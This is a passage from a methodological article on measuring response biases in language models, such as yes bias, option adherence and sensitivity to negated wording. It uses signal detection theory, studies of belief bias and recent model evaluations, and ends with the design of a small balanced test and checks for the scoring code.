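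The two theories can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Suppose one model accepts 70% of correct offers and 30% of incorrect ones, and another accepts 28% and 5%. Their discriminations are 0.40 and 0.23, so under the know-or-guess model the first has far more knowledge. But both have a d-prime of about 1.05, so under signal detection theory they are equally good at telling correct offers from incorrect ones. The only difference is that the second has a stricter threshold (a criterion of 1.11 instead of 0).

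A single pair of rates can't show which theory is right, because each theory has two adjustable numbers and fits any pair where r is at least w. To tell the theories apart, the tester has to change how readily the model accepts the offered option while keeping the questions the same. The theories make these predictions for starting rates of 0.70 and 0.30.

| Incorrect offers accepted | Correct offers accepted, know-or-guess | Correct offers accepted, signal detection |
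|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A plot of these pairs is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC). It is a straight line under the know-or-guess model and a curve under signal detection.

The theories also treat yes bias differently. If a threshold moves by half a unit, a yes-rate of 50% rises to 69%, but one of 95% rises only to 98%. These two shifts are equal on the z scale but not in percentage points. A tester who accepts this theory should therefore average the z values of the two phrasings instead of the rates.

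Pooling answers can also distort d-prime. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes two people who both have a d-prime of 1 but use different thresholds. One accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the other accepts 84% and 50%. Pooling their answers gives 57% and 28%, with a d-prime of only 0.76. Pooling would also lower the d-prime of a language model that used different thresholds for different topics. Pooling easy and hard questions causes another distortion. When half of the valid arguments have a d-prime of 3 and half have a d-prime of 1, the fitted distance is 1.88 instead of 2, and valid arguments seem to have a wider spread than invalid ones.

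### Belief bias in human reasoning

In research on human reasoning, choosing between these theories changed a long-standing conclusion. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, many accept the invalid argument that roses are flowers because both have petals. In a 1983 experiment that Trippas and colleagues describe, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. Discrimination was therefore 0 for believable conclusions and 0.38 for unbelievable ones, and researchers developed many theories to explain why people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

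In 2010, Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this comparison assumes a straight ROC. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict, then got several points per condition by first counting only the "very sure valid" responses as acceptances and adding the less confident ones step by step. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curved line. Believability had changed how readily people accepted an argument, but not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones.

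Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) describe the same situation for any two-class task, including lie detection, where conditions differ only in how readily people give one of the answers. A linear measure can then show a difference in ability that doesn't exist, and more data makes the false difference look more certain. Some differences remain after a change of measure, though. The 1983 rates give a d-prime of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones.

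Defenders of an earlier threshold model replied that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most of the research. They reported that their model fitted the older data significantly better and the new data somewhat better, and concluded that belief affects more than how readily people answer "valid".

Trippas, Dubé and colleagues then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a signal detection model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. Believability had no general effect on people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though it did seem to affect people with higher cognitive ability. The spreads for valid and invalid arguments also did not differ systematically once the analysis allowed for individual differences, so researchers could use ordinary d-prime on plain "valid" and "invalid" answers.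 *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also supported the threshold explanation, using a two-step version of signal detection theory.

But the shape of the ROC may depend on the task. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* applied signal detection theory to arguments of the form "if oil prices rise, petrol prices will rise". It found an almost perfectly straight ROC, although believability again changed only the readiness to accept. A tester therefore can't assume that a theory that works for one kind of question will work for another.

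### Tests on language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built FlipAct, a test that measures the evidence separately from the model's answers. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a particular tool is wise. For example, the tool might be a humidifier and the room either very dry or dangerously wet. A rule scores each question from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring conditions to normal, and "yes" is correct when the score is positive. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's rate of "yes" answers across these scores. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

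The researchers tested 44 open-weight models. Of the 21 that ran without step-by-step reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, 18 were biased against answering "yes". To find out whether this bias was against the word or the action, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A bias toward "no" raises the criterion in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed one, so comparing the two separates it from a bias against acting. Of the 16 models in this check, four mainly had a bias toward the word "no" (a negative yes bias), and the other twelve were still biased against acting after accounting for any bias toward "no" (negative option adherence).

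The yes-rates looked more like the know-or-guess model than a gradual response to evidence. They jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and were flat on either side, and a step predicted new answers as well as the S-shaped curve. No model reliably answered "yes" more often at +3 than at +1. But the score measures how much a tool helps, not how strong the model's evidence is. A model's evidence about whether a tool helps at all could vary in strength without depending on how much the tool helps, so the result doesn't rule out signal detection.

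The flat rates make the exact criterion hard to interpret. In nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50%, so the crossing point came from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of the criterion and the order of the models.

They also tested whether a model's threshold can move without changing its sensitivity. They added a vector to a model's activations that made it more likely to say "yes", then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. In Qwen3 8B, the threshold went from +2.33 to −2.11, while sensitivity went from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models they trained showed a significant change in sensitivity, though for two, including Qwen3 8B, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change.

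Models' criteria on FlipAct were almost uncorrelated with their criteria on When2Call, which tests whether models know when to call a software tool (the correlation was −0.01). A correction taken from one test therefore wouldn't suit the other.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried to shift the threshold by changing only the wording of the prompt. The study asked six open-weight base models, and further-trained versions of them, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Some prompts stated that about 20% of the texts were AI-generated, and others that 80% were. Signal detection theory predicts that this information will change the threshold but not the sensitivity.

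The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically clear in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough under both prompts, the criterion shifted clearly every time, and sensitivity shifted clearly in three. The theory therefore held approximately.

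Laubrock calculated d-prime from how the models' probabilities ranked the texts, so adding the same amount to the log odds of "AI" for every text would not have changed d-prime. A perfectly calibrated judge would shift the log odds by 2.77 for each text. The base models shifted them by only 0.18 to 1.40, but almost equally for all texts. After further training, five of the six models shifted them by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied quite a lot between texts. For these five models, subtracting one constant wouldn't undo the effect of the prompt.

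### Ranking the two members of a pair

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can avoid choosing a threshold by checking which question in a pair gets the higher probability of "yes". A yes bias that raises the log odds of "yes" equally for both questions can't change their order. Zhuang and colleagues call the share of pairs in the correct order "pair direction", and random probabilities would score 50%.

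Perplexity Decider ordered 92.3% of the 2,400 pairs correctly but answered both questions correctly in 74.1%. In the shipping-fee pair mentioned earlier, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 when the price was within the limit and 0.84 when it wasn't, so it ordered the pair correctly but got the second answer wrong.

If the same bias towards "yes" caused all such errors, a single better threshold would fix them. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test pairs themselves, which favours the model, but the share of pairs with two correct answers rose only from 74.1% to 74.2%. For Clef 27B, it rose from 25.0% to 30.6%, still far below the share that the model ordered correctly. The right point for these models to switch from "no" to "yes" evidently differed between pairs.

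Ranking the two questions by their probability of "yes" doesn't always remove option adherence. If the pair is a claim and its negation, a model that always agrees with the offered option gives "yes" a higher probability for the affirmative question. This order is correct whenever the offered option is correct, so the model scores 80% if 80% of the offered options are correct. Comparing two options in the same wording, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", avoids this because the model gives "yes" the same probability for both, which is a tie.

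Ties, where both statements get the same verdict, are common when the tester has only "yes" or "no" answers, and how they are scored can determine the result. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained a small model of the same name to judge mathematical statements and tested it on 200 pairs of a true statement and a corrupted version. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs and was right in 84.1% of those. Its score is therefore 84% if ties are left out, about 34% if they count as failures, and 64.0% if each gets half credit, as in the paper's overall score.

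Half credit is the fair choice because a model that gives every statement the same verdict then scores 50%. When every statement gets a plain verdict, this score equals balanced accuracy, which is (1 + discrimination) ÷ 2 and was 63.75% for Euston. Ranking adds information only when the tester has probabilities or some other graded measure.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee useful decisions. Euston labeled 51.5% of the true statements as false, up from 38.5% before training, even though its discrimination had risen from about zero to 27.5 points.

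### Constant answers and unstable ratios

A model that accepts or rejects everything has acceptance rates of 1 or 0, where z is infinite, so neither d-prime nor the criterion has a value. Testers often avoid this by adding half an acceptance to each count and one question to each total, as Dong and colleagues do for the existing benchmarks they compare with FlipAct. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect offers, this correction gives a model that accepts everything a d-prime of 0 and a criterion of −2.58, correctly showing that it doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect offers and is strongly biased toward accepting.

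The same adjustment can create apparent sensitivity on an unbalanced test. With 160 correct and 40 incorrect offers, the adjusted rates are 160.5/161 and 40.5/41, which give this model a d-prime of about 0.49. Adding amounts in proportion to the number of offers of each kind would make d-prime 0. Here, those amounts are 0.8 acceptances and 1.6 questions for correct offers, and 0.2 acceptances and 0.4 questions for incorrect ones.

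On FlipAct, Dong and colleagues report no criterion when the curve is too flat or the estimate too uncertain. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost everything and has neither a sensitivity nor a criterion. Leaving such values blank is better than replacing them with zero, but the average then excludes the models with the strongest biases, so the number of missing values should appear next to it.

The general correction for chance becomes unreliable well before its baseline reaches 1. It divides by 1 − baseline, so a one-point error in the raw score becomes two points with a baseline of 0.50 and ten points with 0.90. For example, if 95% of 200 pairs are consistent and the expected consistency is 90%, the corrected value is 0.50. The raw score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes 15 points after the correction, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.80. This interval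 treats the baseline as exact. If the tester estimates the baseline from the same answers, a one-point error in it changes the corrected value by about another five points.

### Intervals from whole pairs

The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy assumes that answers are independent, but the two answers in a pair usually aren't. The table shows the standard error of item accuracy for 100 pairs, or 200 questions. All three models have an expected accuracy of 50%, so the usual formula would give each a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

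| Model without knowledge | Correct standard error |
|---|---|
| Always says "yes" to a claim and its negation | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each question | 3.5 points |
| Flips a coin for each pair and keeps to that decision | 5.0 points |

The first model gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its accuracy can't vary. The third gets both right or both wrong, so its 200 answers carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

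A bootstrap that resamples whole pairs works in all three cases. The tester draws pairs at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. The tester repeats this thousands of times, calculates the score each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. For a corrected score, the tester also recalculates the yes-rate and baseline for each sample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both. To compare two models, the tester should use the same resampled pairs for both, as Zhuang and colleagues do, because a hard pair tends to lower both scores.

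The resampling unit has to be larger than a pair when several pairs share a source. Laubrock had 103 newspaper segments from 14 articles and resampled whole articles. A test with many questions on each of a few topics needs to be resampled by topic, especially if the model's lean differs between topics. In that case, adding questions on the same topics would narrow the interval much less than adding new topics would.

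## Writing question pairs so that biases cancel

Every score for question pairs depends on the negated question reversing the right answer. If it doesn't, a model that answers both questions correctly can seem to contradict itself, and correcting for chance won't fix the score.

### Negations that leave the answer unclear

"Isn't Canberra the capital of Australia?" usually invites the listener to agree that Canberra is the capital, so "yes" is the right answer despite the negation. Even when the speaker means the negation, a one-word reply can be ambiguous. As Huang and colleagues explain, an English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, "hai" ("yes") normally confirms the negative, and German and French have special words, "doch" and "si", for rejecting it.

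Their moral stories show that a model's judgment can stay the same while its "yes" changes. When the question was negative, story scores based on the opening word and those based on the whole sentence had a median correlation of only 0.67. The whole-sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from free replies. Reading only the opening word also reversed the measured yes bias in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language.

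Inviting agreement makes some models agree more and others less. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models said "yes" more often when a question was worded to seek agreement. In Parikh's study, however, "right?" made many newer models agree less, and "isn't it?" had a similar effect in a smaller check. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "right?" lowered agreement by 19 points in one of the study's three wordings, 51 in another and 2 in the third, where the neutral question already got almost no agreement.

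Opposites such as "right" and "wrong" can fail too, because an act may be neither. Takayama and colleagues found that models were especially inconsistent when an antonym replaced a word, but this inconsistency is an error only if nothing can fall between the two words.

A negated open question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless right answers, and negating a four-option question with one right answer gives it three. In *NegVQA*, a test for models that read images, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided this by keeping only the right option and one wrong one, so that "Who did not write this book?" had a single right answer. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, got 92.2% of the original two-option questions right but 72.7% of the negated ones. If overlooked negations caused the whole drop, the model overlooked the negation in about 23% of the negated questions.

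### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues measured how the form of a negation affects accuracy. They asked 29 models the same 2,400 questions in two styles, one using "incorrect" or "invalid" and the other using "not correct" or "not valid", as in "Is it not correct that...?" The intended answers were the same in both styles. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

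A model that flipped a coin for each answer would have scored 50%, and one that always said "yes" would have scored 27%, so Sonnet 4.6's answers must have depended in some way on the content of the questions. The published accuracies and yes-rates are enough to calculate how often each model said "yes" to valid and invalid conclusions. The intended answer to a negated question is "no" for a valid conclusion and "yes" for an invalid one.

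| Model | Affirmative questions, valid / invalid | "Incorrect" or "invalid", valid / invalid | "Not correct" or "not valid", valid / invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 99% / 35% | 13% / 54% | 96% / 54% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89% / 13% | 4% / 28% | 81% / 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% / 2% | 0% / 68% | 63% / 38% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% / 97% | 82% / 83% | 86% / 95% |

When the question contained "not", Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to valid conclusions much more often than to invalid ones, as they did without the negation. They could still tell the two apart, but they answered as if the question were "It's correct, isn't it?" Their drop therefore looks much more like a different reading of the question than a failure to reason about probability. Gemma 4 31B seems to have mixed the two readings. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything, so we can tell little from its answers about how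 it read the question.

Models would produce the same pattern if they overlooked "not", but they didn't overlook it everywhere. Their average accuracy was 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?" and 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?", about the same as with "incorrect". The other explanation doesn't fit this difference well either, since "Is it not probable...?" can also sound like an invitation to agree. The researchers recorded only the first word of each reply, so asking for a full sentence would help to settle the matter.

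The safest of the five wordings was "Is it true that...?" paired with "Is it false that...?", where accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.4%. Negated questions were still harder, so a test should report that gap as well. Hasan and colleagues call it polarity sensitivity:

polarity sensitivity = average accuracy on affirmative questions − average accuracy on negated questions

(Their published formula halves this only because it adds two accuracies on each side.) A model that answers every affirmative question correctly but answers each negated question as if it were affirmative has a polarity sensitivity of 1, and its discrimination, yes bias and option adherence are all 0.

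### Wrong options that are hard enough

Each fact needs a correct and an incorrect offer, both in two wordings, as with Canberra and Sydney. Half of the offers are then correct and half of the right answers are "yes". (Revision tests need a similar balance of right and wrong shown answers.)

Offers can differ in difficulty even when their numbers are equal. Suppose a model accepts the correct capital 90% of the time, a country's largest city 50% of the time when it isn't the capital, and the capital of some other country 5% of the time. Its discrimination is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 if the wrong offers are largest cities, such as Sydney for Australia, and 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 if they are capitals of other countries, such as Paris for Australia.

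The conjunction fallacy discussed earlier shows how large this effect can be. In the table, the correct offers are valid inferences from "probably both" to "probably this one", and the incorrect offers are the two-person and one-person versions of the fallacy. The values are calculated from the published results for affirmative questions.

| Model | Discrimination, two-person fallacy | Discrimination, one-person fallacy |
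|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Qwen3 14B beats Gemma 3 27B easily with one set of wrong offers and loses to it with the other.

One way to find plausible wrong options is to ask the open question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and collect the most common mistakes. The mistakes should come from people or from models outside the test, because a tested model's own mistakes would put it at a disadvantage. The correct and incorrect options should also be similar in length and detail, or a model may tell them apart without knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues chose their wrong options at random from the three in the original question, which is simpler but gives no control over difficulty.

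### Crossing the wording with answer order and labels

A pair of questions about approving and opposing an action can show that a model favors an answer, but not whether this is because of the verdict, the word or its place in the list. Huang separated these by independently varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run at different reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations, gave 1,353,104 replies. The main results use 18 of the 20 moral dilemmas.

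In the simpler design, every question appears with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first. If the bias is d₁ in the first version and d₂ in the second, then:

- pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2
- pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

Positive values mean a pull towards "yes" or towards the first answer listed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias of −0.91 mentioned earlier is the sum of a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21. That total applies when "no" is listed last, and it would be −0.49 if "no" were listed first. A tester who always listed "yes" first would have overstated how much the model preferred the word "no".

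The larger design replaces "yes" and "no" with letters. One version asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, another swaps the letters, and each appears in both orders with both "approve" and "oppose", which makes eight versions of each question. Averaging over them cancels the model's moral view and its preferences for a letter or a position, leaving its tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna's preference of 0.42 means it affirmed about 71% of the time. Its word pull in the yes-or-no version was only −0.03, so a tester who balanced wording and order but kept "yes" and "no" would have missed this tendency.

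All 23 configurations had at least one bias distinguishable from zero. Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position pull, but the pull towards the word "no" remained. Luna's overall bias hardly changed with more reasoning, although its tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

These biases also depend on how the questions express the opposition. Huang repeated the experiment on three models, replacing "approve" and "oppose" with two full questions about opposite courses of action. Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and Luna now showed a word pull of −0.29 towards "no". Neither version pairs a question with its exact logical negation, so the 0.42 describes Luna's answers to one kind of question rather than a general trait.

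The choice of dilemmas also affects how much bias a test detects. The biases showed up mostly where a model did not strongly favor one verdict, because a model that did gave the same verdict in every version. A test made up of very easy questions can therefore make a model look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, and its small overall bias combined larger biases in opposite directions that partly cancelled.

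Questions can also ask models to state a decision in their own words instead of answering with "yes", "no" or a letter. Huang also tried this and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of those that both had scored. This method takes more work, but it suits questions where a one-word answer would be ambiguous.

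### Reversing the answers before scoring

Even a balanced test gives wrong results if the scoring ignores the reversed wording. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found this problem in their own earlier audit of 37 language models. The models had answered a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were particular employees, and the audit compared their answers with those of real employees. For 13 of the 68 items, agreement meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere on the same scale. The audit had reversed the human answers to these items but not the models' answers.

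On a scale from 1 to 5, reversing an answer means subtracting it from 6, so a person's 2 becomes a 4. A model that also answered 2 would then seem to be two points off, while one that answered 3 would seem to be one point off, which is its true difference. The mistake could therefore penalise the models that matched people best. It also reversed the sign of the correlation between any reversed item and any ordinary one, which affected 715 of the 2,278 item pairs, or 31%. A model that agreed with everything would have looked like a person with consistent attitudes.

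The corrected scoring changed the order of the models but not the main conclusion that simulated answers were not a ready substitute for human survey data. The revision also corrected the totals for the statistical baselines, but that would not have affected the language models' ranking.

### A small test

The following design uses 100 facts, ten from each of ten topics, and includes every combination of these conditions.

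| What varies | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Offered option | Correct, or incorrect but plausible | 2 |
| Wording | "Is it true that...?" or "Is it false that...?" | 2 |
| Answer format | "Yes" and "no" in either order, or "A" and "B" with both meanings in either order | 6 |

Each fact produces 24 prompts, for a total of 2,400. Each answer format has 400 questions, which form 200 pairs, with 100 questions for each combination of offer and wording.

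The tester finalizes the facts and wrong options before running any model. If several wrong options are equally plausible, the tester picks one at random and uses it in every version of the question about that fact. The tester then sends the prompts in random order, each in a new conversation. The order is random because a model's behavior can vary over time. When Huang resent identical prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, but Luna did so only 85.6% of the time.

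The tester should report the word and letter formats separately, with these results together:

- accuracy for each of the four combinations of offer and wording
- pair accuracy and consistency
- discrimination, yes bias, option adherence and polarity sensitivity
- the position pull, and the letter pull where letters are used
- the share of replies that can't be scored

The intervals should come from resampling whole facts, or whole topics if the model's habits differ between topics. If a model accepts 90% of correct offers and 40% of incorrect ones, and the six formats add no information, the standard error of its discrimination is about 5.7 points. This assumes that the two offers about a fact are independent. The test is large enough to detect strong habits, but ranking similar models would need more facts. With 400, the standard error would be about 2.9 points.

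Before testing a real model, the tester should run simulated answers through the scoring code. The scores should match these values when averaged over both answer orders in the yes-or-no format. Position pull here is the share of first-listed answers minus the share of last-listed answers.

| Simulated answers | Pair accuracy | Consistency | Discrimination | Yes bias | Option adherence | Polarity sensitivity | Position pull |
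|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every offer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, but ignoring negation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first answer listed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the answer key fails to reverse the negated questions, the correct answers will get a pair accuracy of 0 and a polarity sensitivity of 1, so the tester can find the mistake before it affects any model's score.
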